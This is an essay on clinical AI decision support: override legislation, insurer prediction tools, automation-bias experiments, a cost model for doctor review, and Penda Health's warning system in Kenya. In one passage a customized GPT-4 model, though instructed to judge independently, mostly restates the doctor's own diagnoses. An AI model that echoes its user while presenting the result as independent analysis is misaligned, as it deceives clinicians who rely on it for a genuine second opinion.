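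The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers, warned that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without supervision and leave employers unable to deal with mistakes. Legislators then amended the bill three times, and the version that passed was narrower than the letter had warned. It would have barred employers from disciplining a nurse "solely" for an override, so they could still have disciplined one for poor care. That would have left employers a good deal of room, since they could usually point to another reason.

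Newsom vetoed the second bill. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a post on a clinician's blog, reports his objection that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards. The bill expressly did not require the commissioner to rule on whether a worker had met those standards. But the commissioner probably could not always have avoided the question when an employer cited bad care as its real reason for acting against a worker. A panel with clinical expertise might have answered the objection while keeping the protection. California clinicians therefore have a law that supports their judgement, but not the specific protection against retaliation that the second bill offered.

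A federal bill would go further than either. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025) in October, and PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. MeriTalk reported that Markey told a hearing about nurses who could not override software without a superior's permission. According to Modern Action's summary, the bill would require employers to allow quick overrides, train workers to use them, and set up a committee on these tools in which at least half the members are non-managers. The bill covers health plans as well as hospitals, and insurers have used predictions in a somewhat similar way.

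### nH Predict and the discharge date

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It estimated how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes and rehabilitation centers after leaving hospital. Most of the controversy concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run plans for people covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the tool in a 2023 investigation for the health news site STAT. It compared a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of past patients in a database of six million, and produced an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

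A prediction of this kind is based on how long similar patients stayed, so it does not establish that a particular patient can safely go home on the predicted day. Someone with an infection after surgery or nobody to help at home may need longer, and the past stays may have been too short or too long.

Ross and Herman reported that managers had told naviHealth's case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. Suppose a hypothetical case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. Even if the 1% target applied to the whole caseload, it would allow only ten extra days in total, and one patient with a serious setback could use them all. The case manager could override any single prediction, but could not override many without missing the target.

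UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This does not fully answer the report about targets, because a prediction can influence a denial without being the official reason for it.

The treating doctor was in a different position from the hospital nurses. The doctor could keep recommending care, send more evidence, speak to the insurer's physician and support the patient's appeal, but none of this obliged the insurer to pay. The patient could stay while appealing but might receive the bill if the appeal failed, so many families would have had to decide quickly whether to risk thousands of dollars.

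Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and they present this as the tool's error rate. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, patients appealed about two of every 1,000 denials, and nobody knows how many of the other 998 were wrong. The true error rate may be much lower than 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but when almost nobody appeals, many wrong denials can go undetected.

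In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law in this area. He allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

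In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The doubling is worrying, but the insurer changed several review procedures in those years, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of nH Predict.

### Does a required doctor have to agree?

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Under the law, insurers may use AI to review requests for care, but the tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and cannot rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically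 necessary.

SB 1120 would probably not have helped the nH Predict patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage. Medicare's own rules require a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024 guidance, the agency that runs Medicare said insurers could use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but could not end care based on that prediction alone. They first had to assess the patient's current condition.

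Senator Mike Moore's Massachusetts bill, *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence*, is modeled on a California law and would likewise bar insurers from basing treatment decisions on algorithms alone. Such limits are weak, because a quick signature from a doctor may be enough to satisfy them.

An older system at the insurer Cigna shows how quick a doctor's review can be. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica that software compared claims with a list of approved tests for each diagnosis and passed the mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests and did not deny anyone care, because patients had already had the tests.

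The Cigna doctors were formally free to disagree with every rejection, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A reviewer with more time might still not be free to disagree if managers penalized departures from the prediction, as they reportedly did at naviHealth. Requiring a more senior reviewer would not fix either problem. An insurer can more convincingly claim that its reviewers are independent if those reviewers see the treating doctor's evidence, have time to read it and can approve longer care without hurting their own performance ratings.

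Regulators could check much of this by using insurers' records to see how many minutes reviewers spent on each denial, how often they departed from the software's prediction, and what happened to employees who did so frequently. A low rate of disagreement would not prove that reviewers lacked freedom, since the software might be usually right. To find out, regulators could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that patients never appealed.

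## Experiments with planted errors: whether reviewing doctors catch wrong advice

Clinicians want the final decision partly so that they can stop a machine's mistakes. Interviews can't show whether they would succeed, and hospital records seldom can, because someone must first work out which advice was wrong. Researchers therefore plant the errors themselves. They take cases with known answers, show doctors correct advice on some and wrong advice on others, and count how many cases the doctors get right.

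A doctor who misdiagnoses a patient after reading wrong advice might have misdiagnosed that patient anyway. An experiment therefore needs some cases without advice to measure the harm of wrong advice, but two of the best-known experiments include no such cases.

### Wrong advice about images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

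| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced doctors did much better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but almost the same when it was right. Even the most experienced group chose the correct category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias, though its cases were written descriptions rather than images.

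The percentages in the table are a poor guide to everyday screening. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the supposed AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. A rating in a neighboring category also counted as wrong, although it may not always have changed what happened to the woman. And because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, nobody knows how well they would have done alone.

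Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, showing clinicians why the AI reached its answer, in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

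A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The comparison with the baseline shows that bad advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. The explanations marked the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used, but they did little to recover the loss, as the physician Azra Bihorac notes in an essay on teaching with AI (*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, 2026). That isn't very surprising, because the clinician still has to decide whether a highlighted patch of lung looks like pneumonia.

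AI can also err by marking nothing. In July 2026, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* described a University of Nottingham study of this problem that used a commercial mammography tool and eye-tracking cameras. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The errors were the tool's own, but the team deliberately included many of them in the test set.

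On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on 14 cancer-free cases where the tool had marked something suspicious, the median share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area as suspicious when working alone, and only two did so with the AI's prompts.

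The readers apparently found unmarked images reassuring. The cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the missed cancers, but the differences were tiny (e.g. 0.44 against 0.47 fixations per second) and there were only ten readers. If the pattern holds, requiring clinicians to check every warning will do little for patients for whom no warning appears.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of ignoring a confident second opinion.

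### Trained doctors and a language model

Hospitals often propose training as a safeguard. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which Ihsan Qazi's team recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the team planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

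Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The planted advice was a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the case included no such test. A doctor could have caught the error from the antibodies or the missing test.

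Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given sound advice named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was correct. If the averages cover all six cases, and the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct advice, its physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. On that rough estimate, a wrong recommendation raised the rate of wrong diagnoses from 9.5% to 38%.

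Everyone in the trial had taken the training course, so the results don't show that training is useless. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so the physicians given flawed advice may still have done as well as they would have on their own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a follow-up trial to test whether nudges make doctors less likely to accept wrong answers from ChatGPT-5.1. That trial had not begun enrolling at the time of the entry.

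A trial in ordinary care appears to contradict these results, but its evidence is weaker than the paper claims because nobody planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and statistical software could hardly tell them apart. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But a doctor who copied a correct assessment would write much the same note as one who reached it independently.

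### Who should answer first

If doctors follow wrong advice because they read it before they have thought about the patient, making them answer first might help. The critiquing version of ONCOCIN worked this way. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared answering first with reading the advice first in a randomized trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 they had customized for discussing diagnoses.

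In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each written case into the system and saw its answer before giving their own. In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary sources such as Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave its own opinion, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and critiqued both opinions. The physicians could then revise their answers. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

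| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor-first group before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Doctor-first group after seeing it | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the doctor-first group (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Both groups spent ten or eleven minutes per case.

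The doctor-first design also lets researchers count directly how often the AI changed a decision for the worse. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by a single point. About four improvements for each decline is a good result, but it is little evidence of how doctors handle seriously wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and relying on the AI early is a good strategy when it is usually right.

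They also found, unexpectedly, that the model often repeated the doctor's diagnoses, even though its instructions were to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 29 doctor-first cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not seen any doctor's answers, its list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses only 3% of the time. A doctor who consults such a system for a second opinion may therefore get a restatement of their own. Developers could fix this by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own, and Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of this before they buy.

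In other studies, asking doctors to judge a case before seeing the AI's output has not worked well. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew less and less reliable. Judging first did not improve overall accuracy, even though this is close to the situation in which it ought to help. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 studies, found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. The trauma experiment is consistent with this, since clinicians who had already answered mostly kept their answers even when the AI was right to contradict them.

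Some experts still recommend that doctors form an assessment before consulting AI. There is little evidence so far that this makes the next diagnosis more accurate. It may be easier to defend as practice at diagnosing, since doctors who never diagnose without help could lose the ability.

### Skill after routine use of AI

The main evidence that this happens is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises in detail. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centers in Poland had introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

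Before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) during unaided colonoscopies. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other differences between the procedures. If the AI caused the fall, about one patient in 17 left an unaided colonoscopy with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

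That is very uncertain, because nobody assigned the patients at random. Once the AI was available, doctors used it in some procedures and not in others. If they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find, and the detection rate among them would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Three months is also a short period, so seasonal changes or a general trend could have contributed.

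The study also does not show whether doctors became worse at recognizing adenomas or looked less carefully because they had got used to having help. The second would probably be easier to reverse. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on the question and treats the result as an early signal, which seems right.

A hospital that always uses the AI might still find adenomas in more patients, even if its doctors lose some skill. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also covers, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss of skill would matter when the software was unavailable, or when it missed a growth and only the doctor could catch it.

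The design of the software may affect how much people learn. Bihorac reports a Chinese experiment with fourth-year medical students, in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, students solved a difficult case as follows:

- 24.6% of those who had only the reasoning prompts
- 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start
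- 9% of those who had worked without AI

So students with access to answers did no worse than those without AI. But this was one case, and the analysis covered only 389 of the 496 randomized students. Students still learning to diagnose may also respond differently from experienced doctors.

### Doctors with AI against AI alone

As the models have improved, researchers have paid more attention to cases where doctors override correct advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the model helped the doctors so little, though the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

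Everett and colleagues used the same cases and got a much better result with their customized version. They report the score of the model alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the main analysis and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All three are a little higher than the 82% and 85% scored by the doctors who used it, but not significantly so. Better design closed most of the gap between the doctors and the model, but the doctors still added nothing measurable to the model's performance alone. Newer models have long since overtaken those used in both trials.

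Radiologists show the same reluctance to use good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but access to it did not improve their performance on average. His team found that the radiologists gave its output too little weight, which he calls "automation neglect".

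AI does sometimes help doctors. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, AI-supported reading found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. This is plausible, though no trial has tested it.

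Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, but could combine only two to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. The combined estimate was 59% more correct answers with AI. The confidence interval ran from 92% fewer to almost 33 times as many, which is too wide to show whether AI improved accuracy.

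Across two studies of overall diagnostic and management scores, the average improvement was more certain, at 4.9 points (0.65 to 9.12). But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. AI saved no time on average, and in studies that also tested AI alone, doctors with AI did not always outperform it.

Some people conclude that doctors should step aside. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA, argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, their corrections will mostly make the results worse. Its four authors include the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI.

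The American Medical Association took the opposite position in the same month. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the association's new framework keeps doctors central to patient care.

### When review pays for itself

Review can make decisions worse if doctors reject more right recommendations than wrong ones. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Doctors who review them all catch 30 of the wrong ones but also reject 95 of the 950 right ones. Making the advice binding would let all 50 errors through but prevent the 95 mistaken rejections.

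| | Binding advice | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 50 | 20 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 95 |
| Bad decisions in total | 50 | 115 |

These reviewers catch 60% of the errors and accept 90% of the right advice. They still more than double the number of bad decisions, because there is much more right advice to reject than wrong advice to catch.

Bad decisions are not all equally harmful, though. Review removes 30 missed errors and adds 95 mistaken overrides, so it is worthwhile if the 30 would have done more harm than the 95. That is true when the average missed error does more than 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2 times, the harm of the average mistaken override. In general, the break-even ratio is

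r(1 − e) ÷ ce

where *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong advice that reviewers catch, and *r* is the share of right advice that they reject.

The calculation favors review by assuming that a doctor who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing, though the doctor may make a different mistake. It also leaves out the time that review takes. It favors binding advice by assuming that the hospital never uses overrides to improve the software and that staff carry out every recommendation without working around it. The history of hard stops makes that last assumption doubtful.

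Real rates give very different answers:

| Source of the rates | Advice that is wrong | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 60% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Pakistan trial, rough estimate | 5% (assumed) | 62% | 9.5% | 2.9 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 5% (assumed) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 7.4 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 5% (assumed) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 19 |
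| Inexperienced radiologists, at the experiment's own error rate | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 2.4 |
| Drug warnings in Seoul | 93% | 96% | 54% | 0.04 |

For the radiologists and the Pakistani physicians, "caught" means they gave the correct answer despite wrong advice, and "rejected" means they gave a wrong answer despite correct advice. The rates come from artificial tests, so the ratios are illustrations rather than estimates for any hospital.

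The Seoul row shows why doctors should be free to dismiss ordinary drug warnings. Nearly all the sampled warnings were unsuitable, so review was worthwhile even if following a bad warning did only a twentieth as much harm as ignoring a good one. At the other extreme, an inexperienced radiologist reviewing a system with a 5% error rate reduces overall harm only if a missed error is at least about 19 times as harmful as a mistaken override.

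The realism of a harm ratio of three or seven depends on the decision. If wrong advice would give a patient a lethal dose, and a mistaken override would give a slightly less effective one, the ratio is far higher than seven and review is clearly worthwhile. In diagnosis, the ratio is often close to one, because either mistake leaves the patient with the wrong diagnosis. With the catch and rejection rates from the example, review would then do more good than harm only if the AI were wrong more than one time in seven.

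The break-even ratio also rises as the software gets better. If the reviewers in the example kept the same habits and the error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the ratio would rise from 3.2 to 16.5. This is the strongest part of the JAMA essay's case. But as doctors learn that a system is reliable, they will probably reject less of its correct advice, which lowers the ratio, and catch fewer of its errors, which raises it. Nobody has measured both changes together as a system improves.

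Hospitals can also have doctors review only some recommendations. Rajpurkar proposes that AI handle the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians. Suppose the software in the example could pick out 200 doubtful recommendations, containing 40 of the 50 errors, and doctors reviewed only those. At the same rates, they would catch 24 errors and wrongly reject 16 correct recommendations. That leaves 42 bad decisions, fewer than under binding advice or full review. This result depends on whether the software flags its likely errors accurately, and the other ten errors would still reach patients unchecked.

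### What the test cases leave out

The usual objection to these findings is that working through a written case differs from seeing a patient. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the cases came with the history, physical examination and test results already provided. The paper acknowledges that doctors normally have to collect this information themselves, and that deciding what to ask and which tests to order is a central part of diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* observes that most randomized evidence has the same limitation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI alone can outperform doctors who use it, but adds that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

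This objection is serious because the experiments remove the main advantage clinicians claim to have, which is what they learn from seeing the patient. In a written test, the doctor and the AI have the same information, so the doctor can catch a mistake only by reasoning better than the AI.

But catching more errors would not be enough to justify review in the worked example. A doctor who caught all 50 errors would still reject 95 pieces of correct advice, and so make more bad decisions than the software. Seeing the patient would also have to help the doctor recognise when the advice is right, and so override it less often. It may do so, but a vivid impression of the patient can also mislead a doctor.

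Review is also harder in real clinics than in the experiments. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and knew they were in a study, while a doctor on a ward is interrupted and has other patients waiting. Errors are also rarer in real clinics, so doctors may be less watchful. The true catch rate could be higher or lower than in the experiments.

Robert Wachter, a physician who has debated the JAMA authors, concedes more than most of their critics. He expects that AI will eventually make sense of messy real cases, which many doctors had assumed would remain a human skill. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he objects that the JAMA authors neglect what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and choosing treatments, which he thinks patients will continue to value. That is a reason to keep doctors involved in care, but it doesn't follow that they should be able to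 overrule a correct diagnosis.

Researchers can't ethically repeat the planted-error experiments on a ward, because they would be knowingly giving doctors wrong advice about real patients. Instead, they can randomize which clinicians receive genuine advice, follow the patients, and have independent experts re-examine the cases in which the advice turned out to be wrong. This is slower and much more expensive than testing doctors on written cases, and it needs many patients because a good system makes few mistakes to study.

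## Penda Health in Nairobi: warnings that must be read but can be refused

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Since 2024, a language model has checked much of their work. Two studies have randomized which Penda clinicians see the model's advice. The first was done with OpenAI, and the second was led by researchers outside both companies. Neither study planted errors in the advice, so the results show what clinicians do with the model's actual advice about real patients.

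### A button that clinicians often left alone

To use the first version of the tool, AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button in the patient's record and chose the kind of feedback they wanted from the model. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Some of the clinicians they interviewed saved it for complicated cases, and the team concluded that overconfident people won't ask for help they need. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, said in Park (2025), *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, that clinicians did not always have time to read the text and often felt they could do without it.

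In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers judged that 115 replies (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, and found that the final notes at least partly reflected that advice in 67 of those 115 visits (58%). Clinicians took up only about 22% of the advice that could have made their own plans safer.

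Inertia probably explains part of clinicians' apparent preference for the bad advice. The team re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice meant changing the plan.

### One visit

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The software sends the notes to the model, without the patient's name, each time the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record and moves on: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

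| Color | Meaning | What appears | Must the clinician open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark | No |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | No |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up | Yes, and acknowledge it before continuing |

Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red warning, but they can then change the plan or leave it as it was. If they change it, the model checks it again, but the clinician always makes the final decision.

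OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who ordered a blood count and a streptococcus test, then recorded a single diagnosis, acute bacterial tonsillitis. The model flagged that the blood count showed anemia with unusually small red cells, which the diagnosis did not mention, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the record. The model's comment was useful but left out the negative streptococcus test, which makes a bacterial cause less likely. Bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the final notes.

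Yellow warnings, which clinicians can leave unopened, can also matter. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She opened a yellow warning that recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

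Penda had to decide when to interrupt clinicians and which problems warranted a red warning. It first tried running the checks only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs warranted a red warning because nobody can properly assess a patient without them. Gaps in the patient's history mostly did not, because early versions flagged so many that clinicians would have had to completely change how they took notes.

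### Fewer errors in the notes

The study ran from January 30 to April 18, 2025, in the 15 clinics in Nairobi County. Penda randomly assigned the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, the software still ran the checks and stored the results but did not show them.

The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups of 20,589 and 18,990 add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account lists the larger group as 20,859, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings.

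A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. From March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool, diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common in the AI group (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and treatment errors were 12.7% less common (6.8 to 18.3).

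These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, which is a lot for such a cheap tool. But the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

The doctors who did the grading often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one, so it is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

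A more serious problem is that the doctors graded notes and never saw the patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the comparison group. A fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in history-taking, where writing more helps most directly. Grading by OpenAI's own models showed a 19% to 22% drop in treatment errors, larger than the drop the doctors found. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had been writing for a similar model.

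Researchers can get around this by having a doctor examine the same patient, as they did in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, an evaluation at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading a model's feedback. On-site physicians then assessed both versions without knowing which was which. The team also ran laboratory tests for common conditions.

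### Less to show for patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

How patients feel may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), possibly because some patients who want antibiotics for a cold are satisfied when they get them.

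Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Penda's reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of these cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone has to notice a problem to report it, and the doctors' grades suggest that treatment errors occurred in thousands of visits.

One patient died in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the hidden checks had produced several red warnings that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died although the model had recommended giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings for the infant. In the first weeks, the red pop-ups did not always appear, so the software could not ensure that clinicians read them, and it did not yet record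 whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

### Counting the reds that stayed red

Above all, Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. A high rate can mean that clinicians missed the warnings, did not read them, or read them and disagreed.

The hidden checks provide a baseline for this number by showing how often visits would have ended in red without any warnings. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the tool was barely changing what clinicians did. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, found that most were good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them.

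Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching. Managers presented cases in which a red warning had improved a patient's care, and told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers. Some clinicians had been writing up visits after the patient had collected the medicine, so coaches asked them to type during the visit, when a warning could still affect treatment.

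By the end, the rate was 20% in the AI group and still about 40% in the group without AI. The Philadelphia hard stop also roughly halved the behavior it targeted, but by blocking orders. The two measures are too different to compare closely, though Penda's result suggests that hospitals have options between a warning that clinicians ignore and a block.

The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit much of this to the campaign. That is plausible, but Penda also fixed slow responses and adjusted the warnings during the first month, and clinicians had more time to learn. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, and the reduction in errors in ordering tests was slightly larger before the campaign (13.8%) than after it (10.3%). To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach a random half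 of the clinicians who had the tool.

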